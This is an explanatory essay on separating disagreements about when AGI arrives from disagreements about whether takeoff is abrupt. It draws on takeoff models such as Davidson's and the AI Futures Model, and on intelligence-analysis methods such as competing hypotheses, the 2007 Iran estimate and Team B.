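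Two people can disagree greatly about what kind of change takeoff is, even if that disagreement accounts for only a small share of the gap between their predicted dates. If both think the kind of takeoff doesn't affect the date, their disagreement about kind accounts for none of the gap.

In the original example, Anna and Conrad both consider an abrupt takeoff more likely if AGI arrives early. If AGI did arrive by 2030, Anna's probability of an abrupt takeoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78, and Conrad's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. In one of the best-known arguments about takeoff, early arrival goes with a gradual takeoff instead.

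### The claim that slower takeoff means faster progress

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that people mostly disagree about the years before superintelligence, rather than about what it will do once it exists. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be almost as useful, so it would already transform economies and armies. On this view, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay section by section.

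If both sides accept the same date for human-level AI, the growth law puts capability after five years at about 12 on the steady curve and about 4 on the accelerating one. A year before human level, the figures are about 60 and 25. The person who expects the slower takeoff therefore expects more capable AI throughout the wait. Early AI can also bring the final date forward by speeding up research, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues. In the earlier twenty-year example, help from early AI cut the wait to ten years.

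Yudkowsky objects that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable isn't fixed, because it depends on beliefs about how intelligence scales. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to climb a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. The twenty-year example assumes everybody thinks superintelligence needs twenty years of research at today's pace. But someone who expects a sharp takeoff may think only a few ideas are missing, and that they will take eight years to find. Superintelligence would then arrive in eight years on the sharp view and ten on the smooth one.

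Yudkowsky also denies that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time, because the bottleneck is no longer design. If such bottlenecks are common, earlier AI systems could exist for years while economic growth stays near its trend.

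Feedback raises a similar problem. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts the order but thinks the interval could be a month or even an hour. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile near critical mass, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but can grow until something stops it if each produces 1.001.

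Part of Christiano's case now looks right. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was doubling the speed of software engineers at the leading AI companies. AI that can't yet replace those engineers is therefore already helping to build its successors. This doesn't answer the objection about the date, because faster coding is consistent with either view of how much work remains.

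### How hard AGI is to build

The model in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) contains both links that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over. It treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

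The length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, which is four factors of ten, though anything from one to eight factors seems plausible. In a simple calculation with human investment alone, from Davidson's full report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, effective compute grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff takes eight years. Treating the bottlenecks more carefully raises this to twelve years, and then letting AI do a growing share of the research cuts it to five. When Davidson drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median takeoff was about three years.

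The difficulty of AGI, meaning the total effective compute it needs, affects both when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap between the two milestones can't be more than a thousandfold. If AGI is easy, the largest training run will also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can close much of the gap just by using a larger share.

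Davidson's median estimate of AGI's difficulty was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, which gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff of less than a year. With a median of 10³¹, the chance would be about 40%. Davidson found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ operations. So when people disagree about difficulty, those who expect AGI earlier will also tend to expect a faster takeoff.

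If difficulty stays fixed and only the distance changes, the link reverses, and a shorter takeoff means later AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ operations. If the distance is four factors of ten, AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks arrives at 10³² and can help with everything after that. If the distance is two factors of ten, this help doesn't arrive until 10³⁴, so people have to do more of the work themselves. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter in this way delays AGI by three years, which means takeoff starts five years later.

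This puts a number on Christiano's argument. The argument holds for two people who agree on how hard AGI is to build, whereas Yudkowsky's objection concerns people who disagree about that. If someone now expects a faster takeoff, you can't tell whether they expect AGI earlier or later than they did before unless you know what changed their mind.

The speed of progress also affects forecasts of both when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is. Davidson assumed that AI algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, and noted that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also speed up takeoff. Progress did turn out faster. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the original model put AGI at about 2040, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on chips and algorithms. The same correction should also have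 shortened the predicted takeoff, since faster progress covers the same distance in less time.

Capability rises continuously with effective compute in Davidson's model, so the model is little help in judging whether capability will jump. Even so, Davidson gave a continuous takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year, and separately put the chance of a substantial discontinuity near human level at about 6%. Davidson also expected AI's effects on the economy to take perhaps ten years to spread from a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them, if people keep control of the AI, because firms are slow to adopt technology, workers resist it and governments are cautious. Someone could double that ten-year estimate without changing their date for AGI.

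### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Model divides progress to superintelligence into three stages, making it easier to see which assumptions affect the date and which affect the takeoff. It first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The original version extrapolates the "time horizon" measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. This is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model adjusts this trend for changes in the supply of chips and researchers, for help from AI itself and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier.

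The next stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research, making all human researchers obsolete. This stage depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more useful.

The last stage runs from there to superintelligence. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the previous one. In the fastest simulations, better taste alone shortens the doublings, without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With modeller Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling in the median case would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the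 only factor, but doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

Some of the model's assumptions mostly affect the date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, replaces the original model's 33 parameters with eight and leaves out research taste, so Kwa describes it as a model of timelines and not of takeoff. Kwa also criticises the original because one parameter, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Two people who disagree about that parameter could differ by twenty years on the date and still expect research taste to have the same effects afterwards.

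The modellers' own revisions show something similar. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They did so because AI's time horizon had been growing faster than they expected and the latest coding models impressed them. They made only minor changes to the parameters for takeoff. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also became about a year and a half earlier, so the expected gap between the two milestones stayed roughly the same.

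Shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs across the model's simulations. The project's earlier model, built for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the newer model, doublings shorten at least that quickly in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

Part of this link comes from shared parameters. If automation speeds up research a great deal, it does so both before and after AI takes over the coding. The rest comes from the modellers' assumption that when AI gets better at coding quickly, its research taste also tends to improve quickly. This assumption seems reasonable, but it means the simulations aren't independent evidence that early takeoffs tend to be fast.

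Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early takeoff is more likely to be abrupt. If AGI takes longer to arrive, far more computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. That would leave enormous room for quick improvement, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues that a slow takeoff is more likely on short timelines, because there is plausibly less spare computing power now than there will be later. Anna, who thinks that early and abrupt go together, would then have her conditional probabilities backwards. The effect she has in mind and the effect of spare computing power could both be real, and there is no past takeoff from which to compare their sizes.

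### When progress feeds on itself

In the growth law, b is a single number that says how strongly progress feeds on itself. Ord shows where such a number could come from, using a standard economic model of research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly this happens. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient AI means more AI researchers, and

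b = λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.6, raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 changes b (λ − β) from 0.3 to −0.3, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Kwa's simplified model also contains β, but there it has only a modest effect on the date. Setting it to 0.9, near the top of the plausible range, moves the median for automating 99% of AI research from 2032 to 2034. This is probably because companies keep adding chips and staff in Kwa's model, whereas Ord's equation holds the chips fixed to see what AI can do without more of them. Two people who disagree about β can therefore expect different kinds of takeoff but dates only a couple of years apart.

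Ord also points out that equations like the growth law treat feedback as instantaneous, when a real cycle of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the "generation time". It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for a new training run and decades for a new way of making chips. If the generation time has a lower limit, capability can't reach infinity by any finite date, no matter how much each cycle adds. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI shortens the cycles, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

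In the growth law, such a limit can lengthen the takeoff without changing when human-level AI arrives. In the bottom row of the table, human level arrives after 9.2 years and superintelligence eleven months later. If no doubling could take less than three months, because each one needs a new training run, human level would still arrive after 9.2 years, since every doubling before then already takes longer than that. But several of the later doublings would have taken only a few weeks, so the takeoff would now last about twenty months. Lifland and colleagues added a limit of this kind to the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model by including the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect. This lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. Their dates for the Automated Coder got slightly earlier in the same update, for unrelated reasons.

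Acceleration alone doesn't show how far the process will go. Ord notes that if growth rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, and this pattern continued, the curve would never become vertical, though it is natural to extend it that way. More generally, no one can tell from returns observed over a finite period whether growth will eventually explode.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI uses recent data to examine whether today's conditions could sustain an explosion. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so there are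 no additional AI researchers. An explosion with a fixed number of chips and human researchers needs both to improve quickly enough.

The condition for efficiency is that it grows faster than the research effort behind it. Tadepalli's central estimates, in logarithmic units per year, are

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

which is barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is a comfortable 3.45, but both are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws satisfied both conditions. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how wide the ranges are.

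The growth of research effort is in the denominator of both returns, so if a laboratory made the same progress while its research staff grew faster, the estimated returns would be lower. Someone who credits recent progress mainly to hiring can therefore expect AGI soon, as long as hiring continues, and still doubt that AI could keep up the pace alone.

Tadepalli's other results bear more directly on how far the two questions separate. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produce one. Growth in METR's time horizon, which has greatly shifted the AI Futures Project's dates, accounts for almost none of the uncertainty, partly because Tadepalli considers only a narrow range for its recent growth and partly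 because capability is seldom the obstacle to an explosion.

METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines, so efficiency matters to forecasts of both when AGI will arrive and whether there will be an explosion. A forecaster who raises their estimate of algorithmic progress should expect AGI sooner and think an explosion more likely. A new time-horizon result could lead the same forecaster to expect AGI a year sooner but barely change how likely they think an explosion is.

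## How analysts break a contested judgement into parts

In the examples so far, it was clear which assumptions affected the date of takeoff and which affected the kind. Intelligence analysts have to work this out themselves, often with colleagues who disagree and a reader who wants a single answer. Their techniques break a vague question or a finished judgement into written parts that another person can dispute one by one. Although these techniques weren't designed for AI forecasts, most include a step that could separate the question of when takeoff happens from the question of what kind it is.

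### Rewriting the question

In decomposition, an analyst takes a policymaker's original question and splits it into smaller ones that different people could answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual, warns against questions with an assumption built in. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" presupposes that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" presupposes that China will launch the rockets.

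Anyone who answers "When will the intelligence explosion begin?" with a year has accepted that there will be one. Someone who doubts that has to answer "never", which looks like an extremely late date in a survey.

The manual's remedies include turning the question round, breaking it into components, and asking "why?" repeatedly until the real problem emerges. An official who wants to know when the explosion will begin might eventually say that the ministry needs to know how much warning it will get. That is a question about the time between two milestones, and the answer needn't mention a year. A better set of questions might be:

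- When will AI first be able to do all the work of AI researchers?
- Once it can, will better software alone make each improvement come faster than the last?
- How long after that milestone will superintelligence arrive?
- How many projects will be within six months of the leader at that point?

Only the first question is about when the milestone will be reached. The others start from the milestone, so someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can answer the same questions and compare their answers.

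### Listing the assumptions

In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions a judgement rests on and questions each one. This leaves a shorter list of assumptions that matter to the judgement and might be wrong. Heuer and Pherson, in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, explain that analysts fill gaps in their evidence with assumptions about things like a country's intentions, the reliability of a source or the soundness of earlier analyses. People often don't notice they are doing this. One sign is the phrase "It all depends on…", which introduces an assumption the analyst should write down.

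To separate timing from kind, the analyst can ask whether the date of takeoff would change if each assumption on the list were false, and whether the kind of takeoff would change. In the models in the previous section, the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete mainly affects the date, the rate at which ideas get harder to find mainly affects the kind of takeoff, and the pace of algorithmic progress affects both.

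The check's weakness is that a long list of assumptions doesn't show which to examine first. Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a truism that analysts should question their assumptions and says the problem is to determine which ones. His technique identifies them by comparing the evidence with several hypotheses at once.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA in the 1980s. Most analysts, he thought, picked the answer that seemed likeliest, checked whether the evidence fitted it and stopped if it did. They didn't notice that the same evidence often fitted the other answers too. ACH has eight steps:

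1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments that bear on them, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
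4. Reword, merge or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help you choose between them.
5. Read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, and not only the winner.
8. Say in advance which future events would suggest that you were mistaken.

The third step depends on the idea of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer gives the example of a fever, from which a doctor can infer that a patient is ill but can infer little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever.

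In the fifth step, the analyst provisionally chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Supporting evidence counts for little, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis. Heuer doesn't want analysts to accept the table's result automatically, though. An analyst who disagrees with it has probably left out something that influences their thinking, and should add it to the table.

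Analysts need to take particular care when evidence is missing. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would test a nuclear weapon in the near term, and India then tested several. Heuer argues that the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see evidence of a test India was trying to hide. The same question applies to takeoff. A year of ordinary economic growth is some evidence against a gradual transformation that has already begun, but hardly any against an abrupt one, which might give no warning.

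ACH can also show where two people disagree. Each person fills in the same table separately, and then they compare their entries cell by cell. They may find that they disagree mainly about what one experiment implies.

### Why timing and nature have to be crossed

Heuer and Pherson specify that the hypotheses should be mutually exclusive, so that if one is true, all the others are false. Otherwise, evidence against one doesn't support the rest. "AGI will come soon", "AGI will come late", "takeoff will be abrupt" and "takeoff will be gradual" fail this test because one claim about timing and one about abruptness will both be true. An analyst who compared all four might find more support for "soon" than for "abrupt", but this would be meaningless because the two aren't alternatives.

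The solution is to combine the answers. Quadrant Hypothesis Generation, another technique Heuer and Pherson describe, is for problems where two main forces will determine the outcome. The analyst draws a two-by-two grid, writes the extremes of each force along its sides and describes the future in each corner. For example, UNDP, the UN's development agency, crosses fast or slow adoption of technology with high or low social cohesion. Fast adoption can lead either to an inclusive digital society or to one split between a technological elite and everyone else.

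Combining when takeoff comes with what kind of change it is gives four hypotheses: soon and abrupt, soon and gradual, late and abrupt, and late and gradual. They are mutually exclusive only if the terms are precisely defined. Here "soon" means that AGI arrives by 2030, and "abrupt" means that superintelligence follows within a year. A full analysis would also need to include the possibility that AGI never arrives.

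The table below applies ACH to three invented pieces of evidence. C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Soon, abrupt | Soon, gradual | Late, abrupt | Late, gradual | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software projects two years earlier than forecasters expected | C | C | I | I | Yes, of timing |
| A laboratory adds no chips for a year, yet its AI researchers make each improvement faster than the last | C | I | C | I | Yes, of nature |
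| AI companies announce record spending on data centres | C | C | C | C | No |
| Number of inconsistencies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

"Soon, abrupt" comes out ahead. Suppose we then learn that the laboratory had been renting extra chips. We would have to drop the second row, which leaves "soon, abrupt" and "soon, gradual" tied at zero. The table still supports the conclusion about the date as strongly as before, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the kind of takeoff.

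The ratings also contain assumptions. Whether the laboratory's result fits a late arrival depends on how much work remains before AGI. If little remains, faster software progress should bring AGI soon. Both "late" columns should then have an I, and the result becomes diagnostic of timing as well as of the kind of change.

Heuer suggests that analysts can replace the letters with probabilities by asking how likely they would be to see each item if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the first item has a probability of 0.6 if AGI is coming soon and 0.2 if it isn't. The second has a probability of 0.5 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.1 if it will be gradual, and the third has a probability of 0.9 in every case. Start with a 25% chance for each hypothesis, multiply by the three probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

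| | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 62.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Late | 20.8% | 4.2% | 25% |
| Total | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% |

The first item raises the probability of "soon" from 50% to 75% and doesn't affect the probability of "abrupt". The second raises "abrupt" from 50% to 83% and doesn't affect "soon". The third changes nothing. (The multiplication assumes that, within each hypothesis, seeing one item makes the others no more or less likely.)

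The separation is this clean only because the starting probabilities treated timing and nature as independent. Anna, in the previous section, gave an abrupt takeoff a probability of 0.6 and expected abrupt takeoffs to come earlier. The first item's probability depends only on the date, but because of that expectation she would put it at 0.48 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.32 if it will be gradual. The item would therefore raise her probability of an abrupt takeoff to 0.69. Evidence that bears directly only on timing can change someone's mind about nature if that person already believed the two were linked.

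Another difficulty is that there is much more evidence about timing than about the kind of takeoff. Heuer and Pherson warn that the scores may mislead if most of the evidence concerns a side issue. New test results for AI systems appear every month, whereas laboratories rarely stop buying chips to test the effect. With ten items like the first and one like the second, "soon, gradual" would have one inconsistency and "late, abrupt" would have ten. The only evidence about the kind of takeoff would favour an abrupt one, but a reader could easily mistake the gap in scores for overwhelming evidence of a gradual one. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing columns that share a date. "Soon, abrupt" has one fewer inconsistency than "soon, gradual", and "late, abrupt" has one fewer than "late, gradual", however many items about timing are added.

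ACH takes a lot of work, since an analyst with four hypotheses and thirty items of evidence has to make 120 ratings. Artner and colleagues report one critic's complaint that the method is cumbersome and that too many ratings rest on unstated assumptions. The few experiments they found on whether such techniques help had mixed results.

### Indicators

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) deals with existing evidence, whereas indicators are future observations that would show which hypothesis is coming true. The analyst turns a set of scenarios into a list of things to watch, preferably with a threshold for each. Heuer and Pherson recommend setting the thresholds in advance, because people who have taken a position tend to explain away later signs that they were wrong. When colleagues are sharply divided, agreeing on the list can also move the argument away from personalities.

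An indicator that is bound to appear in one scenario doesn't help analysts tell the scenarios apart if it would appear in the others too. Analysts can check for this with Heuer and Pherson's Indicators Validator, which uses a table like the one in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The best indicators are highly likely in one scenario and highly unlikely in all the rest.

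This rule needs changing when each hypothesis combines a date with a kind of takeoff. Suppose one indicator is that AI makes ten years' worth of research progress in a single month of 2029. That is likely only if takeoff is both soon and abrupt, so the Validator would rank it above the experiment with no new chips, which fits both abrupt scenarios. But if 2029 passes without such a month, no one can tell whether the date was wrong or the kind of takeoff was. An indicator of the kind of takeoff should be likely in both abrupt scenarios and unlikely in both gradual ones. An indicator of timing should be likely in both scenarios that share one date and unlikely in both that share the other.

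Heuer and Pherson also suggest combining two scenarios if indicators that distinguish them are hard to find. That would be a mistake here. A late, abrupt takeoff and a late, gradual one might look identical for the next twenty years, but a government would need to prepare for them differently.

### Holding one question fixed

Two people who disagree about takeoff can use a quicker method than a table. They can agree, for the sake of argument, on when takeoff will happen and see whether they still disagree about what kind of change it will be. Then they can do the reverse.

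First, two analysts suppose they have learned that AGI, in an agreed sense, will arrive in 2032, and each says how likely an abrupt takeoff is. If their answers still differ, they disagree about what kind of change takeoff will be. Next, they suppose they have learned only that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year, and each says when they expect AGI to arrive. If those answers differ, they disagree about timing. Repeating each step with another date and a gradual takeoff is useful because people might agree about early takeoffs and disagree about late ones.

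Suppose Mara gives an abrupt takeoff a probability of 0.8 and Felix gives it 0.2. Both think AGI has a 0.7 chance of arriving by 2030 if takeoff will be abrupt and a 0.2 chance if it will be gradual. Mara's overall probability of AGI by 2030 is then 0.60 and Felix's is 0.30, so a survey would show them disagreeing about timing. That disagreement disappears when they both assume the same kind of takeoff. If they instead assume that AGI will arrive by 2030, they still disagree about the kind of takeoff, with Mara giving an abrupt one 0.93 and Felix 0.47. Their difference over timing therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about whether takeoff will be abrupt.

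Anna and Conrad, by contrast, disagree about both whether AGI will arrive by 2030 and whether takeoff will be abrupt. If they suppose an abrupt takeoff, Anna still gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.7 and Conrad gives it 0.4. If they suppose AGI by 2030, Anna still gives an abrupt takeoff 0.78 and Conrad gives it 0.5. They would have to work on both disagreements.

Settling either disagreement can also settle the other. Two people might think takeoff must be either soon and abrupt or late and gradual, but disagree about which. If they agreed on the date, they would agree on the kind of takeoff, and vice versa. They have only one disagreement, so no technique could separate it into two.

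Two people who suppose that AGI will arrive in 2050 need to imagine the same reason for that date, or at least say which reason they have in mind. AGI might arrive then because it is hard to build or because governments delay it. If governments delay it, spare computing power might pile up in the meantime and make takeoff more abrupt.

Cotra's thought experiment, in which AI automates science in 2028, was the first half of this test. It fixed the date, and people still expected very different worlds afterwards. If people assume the same date and the same kind of takeoff but still disagree about what to do, their disagreement has another cause, perhaps how much risk they will accept.

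### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In November 2007, US intelligence agencies judged separately what kind of nuclear programme Iran had and how soon it could make the material for a bomb. In their joint estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), they had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be technically capable of producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, and thought it very unlikely that Iran could do so as early as late 2009.

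Both judgements could be true because the one about the date concerned what Iran could do if it chose to. Iran had resumed its declared uranium enrichment in 2006, while the agencies believed its weapons work was still halted. When it would actually have a bomb also depended on its intentions.

Keeping the questions apart showed where the agencies disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the judgement about the halt, but thought Iran unlikely to have enough uranium before 2013 because of foreseeable technical and management problems. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council itself recorded no dissent on the date, but had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme. If the estimate had given only the number of years until Iran could have a bomb, it would have hidden both disagreements. The State Department's dissent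 also passes the test of holding one question fixed, since the bureau agreed with the others about the halt and still gave a later date.

New evidence changed US intelligence agencies' judgement about whether Iran was seeking nuclear weapons much more than their estimate of how soon it could have them. In 2005 the agencies said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts that a nearly finished draft in June 2007 still said much the same. After significant new intelligence arrived, the agencies reviewed all their evidence, considered whether Iran might be deceiving them, and added an annex of alternative hypotheses about the new information. They reversed their judgement and concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme, but Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, said that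 the timeline for uranium had not changed. That is only roughly true of the published text, because the main date in 2005 was for making a weapon and the one in 2007 was for having enough uranium. The finding about the halt held up well, and senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012.

This separation was lost when President Bush released the main judgements in December 2007. The opening clause about the halt dominated the coverage, and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, called the estimate a great victory. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work, not the declared enrichment that Western governments were trying to stop. But as Treverton points out, the published judgements never said that Iran's supply of uranium, not the weapon's design, would determine how quickly it could build a bomb. Readers therefore weren't told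 how the separate answers were connected. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later suggested a pie chart with a slice for each question, sized by its importance, in which "Is Iran enriching?" would have had a larger slice than "Is Iran weaponizing?"

### Devil's advocates and rival teams

A group can also find the weak parts of a judgement by having someone play devil's advocate, which means building the strongest case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe that case. William Colby, the head of US intelligence, proposed making this a formal role after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. To separate the timing of takeoff from the kind of change it is, the advocate could accept the group's date and attack only its view of what happens next, or accept that view and attack only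 the date. Artner and colleagues caution that in some studies the exercise left people more confident in their original view.

A version that takes more resources uses two rival teams, which receive the same information, write separate assessments, and then confront each other. The best-known case began because a board of outside advisers to President Ford believed that official estimates understated Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the government let outsiders, known as Team B, examine the evidence that its own analysts, Team A, had used for their estimates. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) records that there were three B teams, two for technical questions and one for Soviet objectives.

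The committee found that there was give-and-take on both sides in the technical panels, and that the outsiders on them clearly made a constructive contribution. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, made some useful technical criticisms, but neither side moved much on the broader issues.

The panels differed in their members as well as their subjects, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to each, or conclude that experts can settle questions about hardware but not about purpose. The committee put much of the blame on the membership. The objectives panel represented only one segment of opinion, so the committee considered its result predetermined. The panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to be producing alternatives to the current one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists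 to argue with famous outsiders.

Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, compares the Team B exercise with rules that two theorists of argument proposed for a fair debate. Each side should present its case and then face the strongest attacks on it, and an outside party should decide only after both cases have been tested. Team B members instead leaked their conclusions to the press before the process was over. Mitchell also quotes Stansfield Turner, later director of central intelligence, who thought polarising the teams had backfired because the CIA's analysts expected extreme views from the other side and took extreme positions themselves in self-defence.

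Two senators on the committee defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that choosing people who disagreed with past estimates is a reasonable way to find out why those estimates were wrong. Malcolm Wallop said the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, and objected that the committee had refused to ask which side was right. He said the official estimates had predicted first that the Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it wouldn't greatly exceed that number.

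Wallop's standard doesn't favour the panel either. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Heuer's advice about India was only that missing evidence might not rule out a hypothesis, which doesn't mean that it supports the hypothesis.

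The two sides could agree about the missiles and still disagree about what the missiles were for. According to Wallop, the official estimates judged Soviet forces by the American doctrine of deterrence, which held that neither side could win a nuclear war, while the panel thought the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win one. A larger number of missiles was consistent with both views, so a more accurate count couldn't settle the disagreement. Much of the argument about the nature of takeoff is similar, because two people can accept the same test results and disagree about whether they show a useful tool or the start of a runaway process.

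Team B's supporters also objected to dividing up the problem at all. Moynihan said the team's goal was to place Soviet weapons within an overall strategy. Similarly, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the panel's report, lists the habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation as one of the failings of intelligence analysis. An analyst who studies the dates of AI takeoff separately from the kinds of change involved could likewise miss how one affects the other.

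If one team argued that AI takeoff would be soon and abrupt, and a rival team that it would be late and gradual, each would have to defend a date and a kind of change together. A good argument against either half would seem to defeat its whole position. It would be better to hold two contests, one about the kind of takeoff with both teams assuming the same date, and one about the date with both assuming the same kind. Repeating each contest with a different assumption would show whether changing the date alters the argument about the kind of takeoff, which is the connection Team B's supporters feared analysts would lose.

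## Whether the techniques improve analysts' judgement

Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that structured techniques take too much time. Researchers have run only a few experiments on whether the benefits justify the time, nearly all of them on ACH. ACH has done poorly as an aid to accuracy, but the experiments are much less informative about whether it helps people discover what they disagree about.

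### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) recruited fifty trainee analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a test problem. The other half tackled the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

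In the problem, a government has captured a man from a region with four tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had to work out which tribe he came from, using twelve facts about him, such as which languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a 46% chance that he is from the Conda, 31% the Dengo, 15% the Bango and 8% the Acanda.

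| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which evidence was diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether a changed assumption would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
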